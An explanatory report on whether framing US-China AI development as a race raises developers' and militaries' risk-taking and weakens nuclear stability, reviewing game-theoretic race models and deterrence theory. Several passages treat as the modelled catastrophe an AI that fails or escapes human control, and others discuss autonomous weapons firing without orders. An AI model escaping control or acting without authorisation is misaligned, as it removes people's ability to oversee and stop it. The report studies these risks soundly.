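# Does race framing in US-China AI competition drive risk-taking and weaken military stability?

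## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Officials, executives and defence analysts, most of them American, often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI news site Transformer, dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2025 the White House called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Critics think this framing leads developers and armed forces to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and makes a crisis between two nuclear powers harder to control. Defenders reply that the competition exists whatever anyone calls it, and that a country in the lead can take the time to be careful.

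The dispute mixes three claims. The first is that race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one will win and the other lose, increases risk-taking. The second is that what each side believes about the other's control over its military AI affects how stable their relations are. Control here means the ability of commanders to make a system do what they intend and to stop it. The third is that Chinese concerns about American military AI reflect China's relative position, meaning how far it is ahead or behind in a given capability.

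These claims fit into one causal chain. Race framing changes what people believe about the stakes and about the rival. Those beliefs change how much risk developers and armed forces accept. The resulting systems, and the suspicions that accompany them, then change military stability. The claim about relative position fits less neatly because it offers a different source for the same beliefs. If Chinese strategists worry about American AI because China is behind, they would still worry if Americans stopped talking about a race.

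The first half of the chain, from framing to belief to accepted risk, appears in a passage that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, wrote in January for the Department of War's AI strategy (2026). He told commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future", that speed therefore wins, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend.) He gives the framing and the belief as reasons for accepting the risk. But the passage doesn't show that the framing led him to accept it, because an official who had already settled on speed for other reasons could have written much the same thing.

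### Framing, racing and the incentive to race

Racing means speeding up development or deployment in response to a rival, whether or not anyone calls it a race. Racing and race framing can each occur without the other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, even allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 processors to China under certain conditions. This is hard to square with racing, at least if winning means building the most capable systems first. Developers can also rush without a foreign rival. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people) as one between companies, most of them American.

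Developers can cut corners even without a competitor. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Its developers were under pressure from schedules and a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 American servicemembers.

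In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2026) distinguishes between racing and being in a situation that rewards it. People may race even when going fast does not serve their own interests. She compares this to champions playing furious chess at an event that awards its prizes for checkers. The distinction matters because "we must hurry, since they are hurrying" is a good argument only if the incentives reward whoever arrives first.

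Racing also needs a test. Scharre borrows one from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who reserved "arms race" for military spending that grows abnormally fast under pressure from a rival, at more than 10 per cent a year compared with a normal 4 or 5. American spending on military AI was far below the scale of an arms race in fiscal year 2020, at about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. That figure is old, and military spending is a poor test for AI because private firms do most of the investing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concluded in *Against racing to AGI* that no race to AGI was under way, because they saw little government investment in frontier systems, researchers still moving between countries, and many leading models with openly published weights.

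Three sources for the claim that China is not racing to AGI rely on the same researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him, as do Rendall and colleagues, and Transformer's article draws on a paper he co-wrote. He may well be right, but these are not three independent findings. Transformer also reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI blueprint, never mentions AGI. Anyone can check this, but it is weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces are doing.

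Race talk and haste could occur together because the talk causes the haste or because competition causes both. If the talk causes the haste, it should come first, at a time when the rival's capabilities are not changing. People who have heard it should accept more risk than colleagues who know the same facts about the rival but have not heard it. Caution should return when leaders drop the language, even if the rival keeps up its pace. If competition causes both, talk and haste should rise sharply together after a visible advance abroad, and changing the language should have little effect on conduct.

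The race may also be a pretext. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the arms-race story as a political tool for limiting regulation. If the story is that flexible, one would expect politicians to use it to justify opposite policies, and they have. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted chip exports in order to beat China, while David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant getting the whole world, including Chinese developers, to use American technology. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Sacks then cited R1 as evidence that the revocation was right. R1's release is very unlikely to have prompted a decision made that day, though a general belief in the race may have.

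These patterns can occur together and may reinforce one another. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe a loop in which each country sees the other's faster investment as a sign of hostile intent and responds, and the response is then taken as proof that the race was real all along. Rendall and colleagues fear that China, which they believe is not yet bent on racing to superintelligence, may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. If such a loop is under way, evidence gathered late will show framing and racing together but reveal little about which came first.

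### Stability between two nuclear powers

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up arms quickly. The United States and China would have it if neither felt that waiting was dangerous, either during a crisis over Taiwan or in the peacetime years after it. Crisis stability is the part that concerns incentives to strike first once a confrontation has begun. It would fail if Chinese commanders in a Taiwan crisis decided that their missiles might soon be destroyed. Arms-race stability concerns incentives to build up forces in peacetime. It would fail if China built more missiles each time the United States got better at finding them, and the United States then built more in response.

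Both depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. China protects its own partly by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite fear that AI could find such submarines and launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart even an AI far beyond human ability. This disagreement matters less to the causal chain than it might seem, because a government that wrongly thinks it is about to lose its deterrent may be just as quick to attack as one that is right.

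Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows because one side unknowingly crosses a line the other has drawn. For example, an American drone might follow its programming into airspace that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, regards as closed. Drones have already figured in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington.

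A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Scharre, drawing on Robert Jervis and Charles Glaser, notes that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself and may even deter it, but the rival's reaction can cause harm. If the US Navy automated its defences in the western Pacific to respond faster, and the PLA did the same to keep up, the fleets' relative speed would be unchanged and people on both sides would have less time to think. The dilemma worsens if either side expects a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, because coming second then looks intolerable.

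### What military AI covers

Armed forces use or want AI for recruiting, logistics, intelligence analysis, surveillance, advice on targets, autonomous weapons and early warning of nuclear attack. Hegseth's strategy covers most of these uses. One of its projects, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for use "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). He also wants the department to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This order links the commercial contest to the military one, because the armed forces would have a month to make up any testing a company skipped to release a model early.

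Most military uses of AI have little bearing on nuclear war. If a logistics program orders the wrong spare parts, it wastes money and someone notices the mistake. But an error in targeting advice, autonomous weapons or early warning can look like an attack, or cause one, before a person has time to intervene. CNAS gives several reasons for this. Operators may be unable to recall an autonomous system that has lost its communications, even after their leaders have agreed to a ceasefire. When such a system fires, the other side cannot easily tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Early-warning software has almost no real examples to learn from because nuclear attacks are so rare, and people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should.

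CNAS also argued that machines could not follow broad guidance that a human officer would understand, such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". This objection is weaker now, because language models in 2026 interpret such instructions far better than the systems of 2021 did. The difficulties with recall and with reading intent remain, because they don't depend on how capable the machine is.

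### The two positions

The standard warning about race framing comes from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. In their account, the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, with laboratories competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing national ambitions. But people choose how to describe such a situation, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Their warning applies even where no race exists, since a false belief about a rival can lead developers to shorten testing just as a true one can.

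The reply begins with what happens to countries that fall behind. Scharre rejects the arms-race label but gives the example of industrialisation. China accounted for roughly a third of world manufacturing in 1790 and 6 per cent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Pascal and Hwang also dislike the label in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019), but they still want the United States to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make its systems safe, which is impossible for a country running neck and neck with a rival. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), goes further and argues that faster development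 could improve strategic stability, because the ambiguous period before AGI may be the dangerous one and it is better to get through it quickly.

Much then depends on whether leads last and whether a leading country would use its lead to proceed more carefully. Arbel and Tokson doubt that leads last, because OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and chip-making machinery have held for decades. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration, which has shown little concern for alignment, would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. The usual reason for racing is that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, that country's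 rival has a strong motive to stop it by force.

The two camps are partly arguing about different things. Aschenbrenner defends competing, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worry in part about how people describe the competition. A government could compete by funding military AI heavily, yet test it slowly and never mention a race.

### Which evidence bears on which link

No one kind of evidence reaches every part of the chain.

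| Kind of evidence | Link it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | From beliefs to accepted risk | Whether real decision-makers hold those beliefs |
| Deterrence theory | From suspicion about a rival's control to stability | How large the effect is |
| Experiments | From framing to beliefs, and from beliefs to accepted risk | Whether officials act as the participants do |
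| War games | From new systems and suspicions to escalation | How much the designers built in |
| Records of decisions | Whether officials gave the race as a reason | Whether they would have acted the same without it |
| Past arms races | The whole chain, outcomes included | Which of many causes did the work |
| US-China talks | What each side professes to believe about the other's control | What it believes in private |
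| Chinese defence writing | Whether concerns follow relative position | Whether commanders share the writers' views |

The advantage of experiments over everything else in the table is that the researcher can change the wording while keeping the rival the same. Models mostly leave wording out. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. If the rivalry is bitter and the state is close behind, it risks deploying. Framing could enter such a model through the degree of hostility between the players, but other methods are needed to test whether speeches and strategy papers raise that hostility.

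## Formal models of races that trade safety for speed

Game theory can show how much risk a rational competitor would accept, given what it wants and what it believes about its rival. Since 2013, researchers have modeled technology races in which moving faster helps a competitor win but also makes a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner, more likely. These models replace vague words such as "hostility" and "lead" with quantities, so anyone who thinks race framing is dangerous can state which quantity it changes and how large the change must be to matter.

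### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.

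Once a team has won, only its own precautions matter. If it chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

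Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability, and call the difference between them the gap. A gap of 0.2 means that the weaker team can draw level only by running at 0.2 less safety than the stronger one. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and its success is worth 1 − enmity to the follower, so this option is worth *s* × (1 − enmity).
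- It can overtake. It must then cut its own safety to just below *s* − gap, and that is also its chance of success, so this option is worth just under *s* − gap.

The follower holds back as long as *s* × (1 − enmity) is at least *s* − gap. Subtracting *s* from both sides and rearranging gives

*s* ≤ gap ÷ enmity.

The leader wants the most safety that still lets it win, so it sets its safety level at the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, explaining only that at this level the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. Lower safety levels can also be stable if the follower has already cut its own precautions, so the rule describes the safest stable outcome.

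| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

In the second row, the leader's caution is 0.5, so holding back is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the follower. Overtaking is worth just under 0.3, so the follower holds back. If the leader raised its caution to 0.6, holding back would be worth 0.36 and overtaking almost 0.4, so the follower would try to overtake. The leader wins in every row, but it has to give up more caution to do so when the rival is closer or more hostile.

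Nobody knows the gap between the teams' capabilities before a race starts. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67 per cent when enmity is 1 and 42 per cent when it is 0.5.

### Where race framing would enter

Race framing could affect either enmity or the gap between the rivals. In its starkest form, it implies an enmity close to 1. If it moved enmity from 0.4 to 1, the chance of disaster in the example would rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Warnings that the rival is right behind affect the gap, or at least what people believe it to be. A leader that is 0.2 ahead but thinks it is only 0.05 ahead will run at 12.5 per cent safety when its real lead allowed 50 per cent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites Albert Einstein's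 regret about the atomic bomb. He wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

The derivation also shows that the follower's enmity limits the leader's safety. The paper's formula hides this because Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. The leader's own enmity has no effect, since the leader is going to win anyway. If the United States is ahead, American talk of beating China raises the risk in this model only if it convinces Beijing that an American victory would be ruinous, or convinces Washington that Beijing thinks so. This mechanism is narrower than the general complaint that race talk makes people reckless.

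The same formula also supports the case for a large lead. At an enmity of 0.4, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero, which is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's argument. But if the United States doubles its lead by restricting chip exports, and enmity also doubles because China takes the restrictions as proof of hostile intent, the ratio is unchanged and the risk stays at 50 per cent. Such a policy reduces the risk only if it raises the lead proportionally more than it raises enmity, and the model does not predict whether it will. The model also assumes that the leader uses its whole lead for safety, which Rendall and colleagues doubt the Trump administration would do.

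In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderate lead over a bitter rival may be more dangerous than no lead at all. A state that is close behind risks deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. The paper compares this to the end of a footrace. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are level will not cheat if they are likely to be caught, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting the corner. The effect of most factors in the model depends on the situation, but greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. If race framing does raise enmity, this is the best theoretical reason to worry about such framing.

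### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, races in which they know only their own, and races in which they know everyone's. To their surprise, the first case was never the most dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

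A team that knows only its own strength takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When every team's strength is public, the leader takes risks whenever its closest rival is near, which happens more often than a weak team winning. In this model, news of a small gap, such as the four months between OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek's, would do harm by encouraging the leader to take risks.

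The paper's abstract states without qualification that more knowledge means more danger, but the body shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 50 per cent with no knowledge, 78 per cent with private knowledge and 67 per cent with public knowledge.

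Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the result also depends on how much luck the model allows. In the original model, the state with the higher score always wins. In their version, it wins only with some probability, which depends on "decisiveness", or how much a small advantage in performance raises the odds of victory. With an advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and practically always if it is 50. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, because everyone knows how effort turns into success, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works.

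In their model, states that learn they are far ahead of or behind a rival compete less, while states that learn they are close to one drop their precautions to win. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and found that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's conduct affects everyone's safety, because a state's own care then protects it less.

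In both of these models, the competitors choose once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can instead change their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits.

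Two patterns of behaviour can be stable in this model. In one, both firms go at full speed for ever. In the other, called pacing, the firm that is behind still races to catch up, but the leader may pause until its rival or safety research reaches it. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. Pacing cannot last when the danger of an all-out race is low, and racing for ever stops being an equilibrium when that danger is high.

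In between, either pattern can hold, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's numerical cases, a leader that slows down against a rival that will race regardless gets a payoff of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of about 1.5 per cent. If the rival would respond by pacing too, the leader does better by slowing down. Race framing could therefore do damage here without changing either side's goals, simply by persuading each that the other will never slow down.

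Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm can hide new capabilities for six months and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. A firm that cheats can then gain a lead of three months' full-speed work before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if cheating is detected quickly enough, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could speed up detection.

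The two models involve different kinds of information, which is why this result seems to reverse the 2013 one. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rival is, and can respond only by choosing their own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether the rival is keeping an agreement, and can respond if it is not. A US agency that publishes an estimate of China's position provides the first kind of information, and inspection of a training run provides the second. The models give a reason to be wary of publishing such an estimate in a close and decisive race, but no reason to avoid inspection.

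### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, argues that even a terrible shared risk would not restrain bitter rivals. In the model, two states compete to deploy AGI. If the system is safe, the state that deploys it takes the prize, and if not, both suffer the same loss.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AGI system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. A safe AGI is worth 2 to the state that deploys it and nothing to its rival. Deployment reduces the deploying state's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 10. A state that deploys can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −1.4, while a state that waits as its rival deploys can expect −0.2 × 10 = −2. The state deploys, even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss from waiting.

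The expected loss from catastrophe, 0.2 × 10, appears in both sums, so it cancels. With these numbers, a state deploys as soon as AGI is worth more than 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 3.75. If the loss from catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, the first threshold stays at 1.25 and the second rises to 26.25. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, which widens as the catastrophe gets worse, the "suicide region".

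Tan also finds that the cancellation holds for any division of the prize, but the width of the region depends heavily on what the loser gets. In the example, if the loser receives 40 per cent of the value, states wait until AGI is worth 6.25, the level that a planner who cared about both states would choose. Race framing in the strict sense means assuming that the loser's share is zero.

The other result applies when a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it believes its own is 80 per cent safe and the rival's 60 per cent, the losses no longer cancel. Deploying an AGI that is worth nothing then yields −3, while waiting yields −4. The scale of the catastrophe matters again, but a larger one pushes the state to deploy sooner. A government that fears AI accidents and distrusts its rival's engineers would therefore be in the greatest hurry. Tan calls this extra incentive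 a "saviour premium".

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Some of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, and a pausing state that wins has none. The harm from losing control is a multiple of the value of a safe win.

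The paper's appendix gives two thresholds for a race in which the states are level, the loser gets nothing and there is little technological uncertainty. Both states race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

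A capability lead changes the outcome, sometimes for the worse. When the harm from losing control is set at 3, two equally capable states can trust each other and pause together. If one state has a capability advantage of 0.2, it pauses regardless of what the other does, and the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake a careful rival. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

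The two papers disagree about whether one state's restraint reduces the danger. Tan assumes that if a state holds back, its rival immediately deploys a system just as likely to fail. Restraint then protects nobody, and the cost of catastrophe cancels out because it is the same whether or not the state deploys. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, because it may still win and would then do so safely. The cost of catastrophe therefore favours caution. Changing only this assumption in Tan's example changes the result. If waiting cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent, waiting would cost a state 1 instead of 2, and a state facing an AGI worth 2 would wait.

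Both assumptions are questionable. Tan defends his by treating the race as already under way and assuming that the rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the RAND Corporation, in which states choose before the race begins and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. But *Against racing to AGI* found in 2025 that no such race was under way. In Tan's model, safety also improves with time, so both states would be safer if both waited, but his comparison omits that possibility.

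Roussel and colleagues use "pause" to mean taking maximum precautions. A state that does so can still win the race, which a real moratorium would not allow. They also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, and their evidence includes the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked.

In the main model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping development ends the risk, and a higher danger always shortens the race. In an extension, technology that already exists goes on producing risk after development stops. Competitors then respond to how fast the risk grows with further progress rather than how high it already is, so a severe but constant danger cannot stop the race. Raising the danger by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because competitors who already face a high chance of ruin have little future left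 to protect. Warnings about the next AI system might therefore restrain governments, while warnings that persuade people that disaster is likely whatever anyone does might have the opposite effect.

### How strong the pressure might be

Most of these models predict the direction of an effect but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) tries to estimate sizes for three American companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, if the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all observe the same limit on the share of computing power that goes to research, set to maximise their joint value, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

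Gan measures the pressure to race by how much an extra month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly risks added up) before a company will accept it. The required reduction is 8.3 per cent. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.50 from each company's neglect of the danger its speed creates for the others, and 7.5 from competition for the market, since arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning it. Under the common limit, only the impatience component remains.

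The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on which of the two forces is removed first, because they multiply each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common limit. Removing it after the neglected danger closes 39 per cent, and the average of the two orders is 65 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69, 20 and 44 per cent. The contest therefore accounts for most of the pressure on the marginal decision in Gan's main case, but not for most of the overall risk under every reasonable set of assumptions.

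The 7.5 points also come from assumptions rather than measurement. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is more useful for showing how outcomes change with the strength of the contest. If the contest is half as sensitive to arrival dates, the companies take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49 per cent. If it is twice as sensitive, they take under 15 months and the chance is 81 per cent. These figures give some idea of how much the risk could change if race framing affects how important executives think it is to arrive first.

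This calculation includes no foreign rival. Going from two American companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. One company slowing down alone would not achieve much. If it slows to the jointly optimal pace, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power that goes to research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the common limit would achieve.

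In the model, companies respond to extra safety work by racing harder, which offsets some of the benefit. If every company raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a stronger version of this effect, in which making a technology safer can raise the total risk by leading states to deploy more dangerous versions of it. For similar reasons, Gan expects little from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed.

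In Gan's model, companies would slow to the jointly optimal pace if all of them published their findings immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. But the model leaves out foreign competitors, who would also see those findings. An official who thinks the contest with China matters most would see immediate publication as helping China.

### What the models take for granted

These models take enmity, the loser's share of the prize and the reward for arriving first as inputs, so they cannot test whether race framing changes those inputs. They come closest in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model and a similar range in Roussel and colleagues' model, where expectations alone determine whether the players race or show restraint. Even there, researchers would need separate evidence that race framing shifts those expectations.

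Applying a model of firms to states is also difficult. Fudenberg and Koh's players maximise profit, and only a footnote suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A government can impose a common limit on companies in its own territory, but nobody can impose one on two nuclear powers. A state may also value security or prestige, which a profit function leaves out. In addition, a state is not a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also wants to win the next election, and may therefore do things that make little sense as national strategy.

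In most of these models, the disaster is an AI that fails or escapes control rather than a war. *Safety Not Guaranteed* counts unintended escalation among the shared risks, but treats it as another kind of accident. None of the models describes a crisis in which one side must guess whether the other's commanders control their own systems. The models therefore help explain how much risk competitors accept while building AI, but hardly help explain crisis stability.

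Finally, the players always act in their own interest as they see it. Grace worried that people may race when it is not in their interest, and a model of rational players cannot represent that mistake. Testing for it requires human subjects, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

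## Deterrence theory on a rival's control over its military AI

Deterrence theory is the study of how states persuade one another not to attack, and since the early Cold War it has covered the kind of crisis that race models leave out. Applying it to AI still mostly means reasoning from plausible assumptions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that armed forces have barely begun to bring AI into their nuclear systems, so nobody can yet measure its effect.

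### Five pathways to instability

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) sets out five pathways by which military AI could make war between the two countries more likely. Stokes, its lead author, explained them to a congressional commission in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024). One way to sort them is by how much of each danger would remain if both governments were certain that commanders could direct and stop every system.

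| Pathway | How it could lead to conflict | Does it depend on perceived control? |
|---|---|---|
| Military balance | Many small improvements add up to an edge that makes war look winnable | Hardly at all |
| Decision-making and information | Leaders have less time, receive worse information and face attempts to mislead them | Partly, if they think the rival is relying on faulty machines |
| Autonomous uncrewed systems | Leaders use drones more freely, and drones cross unseen lines or malfunction | Mostly, except where leaders escalate on purpose |
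| Intelligence and surveillance | One side finds forces that the other thought it had hidden | No, since the fear is greatest when the system works |
| Command, control and communications | Each side gets better at directing its own forces and disrupting the other's | Partly, if they fear that cut-off units will act alone |

Stokes thinks the overall military balance is perhaps the most likely source of risk. He expects many of the early gains to come from dull improvements in maintenance, logistics and training. That risk has little to do with a rival's control over its military AI, which limits how far better assurances about control could reduce the danger.

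Control matters more where nuclear weapons are involved. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the danger of a given use of AI depends on what role humans play, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. Only the last of these factors is purely a matter of capability.

### Mistaking an accident for an order

Fear of an accidental attack can do harm before any accident happens. If American commanders believe that Chinese air defences may fire without an order, they will probably keep their crews on higher alert and let them shoot back sooner. Chinese crews then face ships that are readier to fire, and may not know why. The 2021 CNAS paper points out that an accidental attack can also come from a working system that follows its programming in a situation nobody foresaw.

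After a shot, the other side has to decide whether someone ordered it. The following calculation is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. The automated defences of a warship fire at a foreign aircraft during a standoff. Beforehand, the aircraft's government put the chance of a deliberate order at 10 per cent. An order always produces fire. Without an order, the defences fire anyway with probability *a*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that someone ordered the shot:

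0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × *a*)

| Believed chance of firing without an order | Expected chance of a shot, before the incident | Chance that a shot was ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 92% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 69% |
| 20% | 28% | 36% |

A government that trusts its rival's control over military AI will therefore tend to mistake an accidental shot for an attack. A government that distrusts that control will probably excuse the shot, but it enters the standoff thinking a shot is more than twice as likely as the trusting government does.

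Misjudging a rival's control over its military AI may do more damage than either trusting or distrusting it. Suppose the government retaliates when it thinks an attack was probably ordered, which here means when it puts the chance of unordered fire below about 11 per cent. If the true chance is 20 per cent but the government believes it is 1 per cent, it will retaliate against an accident in 18 per cent of such standoffs. If the true chance is 1 per cent but the government believes it is 20 per cent, it will never retaliate, even though one standoff in ten brings a deliberate attack, and a rival that noticed this could attack and blame the software.

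Horowitz gives a reason to expect such errors. When a technology is new, hype leads people to think it works better than it does, and users stop looking for mistakes. Later it may work better than they believe. He is writing about armed forces' confidence in their own systems, but their rivals could easily believe the same hype. If they did, accidents would be frequent in the first years of deployment, and rivals would assume they had been ordered.

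### Acting before faster machines do

In practice a government could gather more evidence than a single shot by waiting to see whether others followed, or by telephoning the other capital. AI may leave less time for either. Some Chinese scholars call combat too fast for people to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". The 2021 paper from CNAS warns that competition could push armed forces into such combat against their wishes, as each automates to keep up with the other. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if a rival's machines could "make decisions faster, even if they're bad".

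A commander who expects to lose once AI weapons start firing has a motive to fire first. This pressure depends on both the speed of a rival's weapons and how much control its officers are thought to have over them. If a Chinese officer must approve every strike, and Americans believe this, they have at least as long to respond as the officer takes to decide. If they don't believe it, they must plan for strikes at machine speed. CNAS also warns that armed forces could shorten testing for fear that a rival will deploy first, which would make accidents more likely just as the time to recognise them was shrinking.

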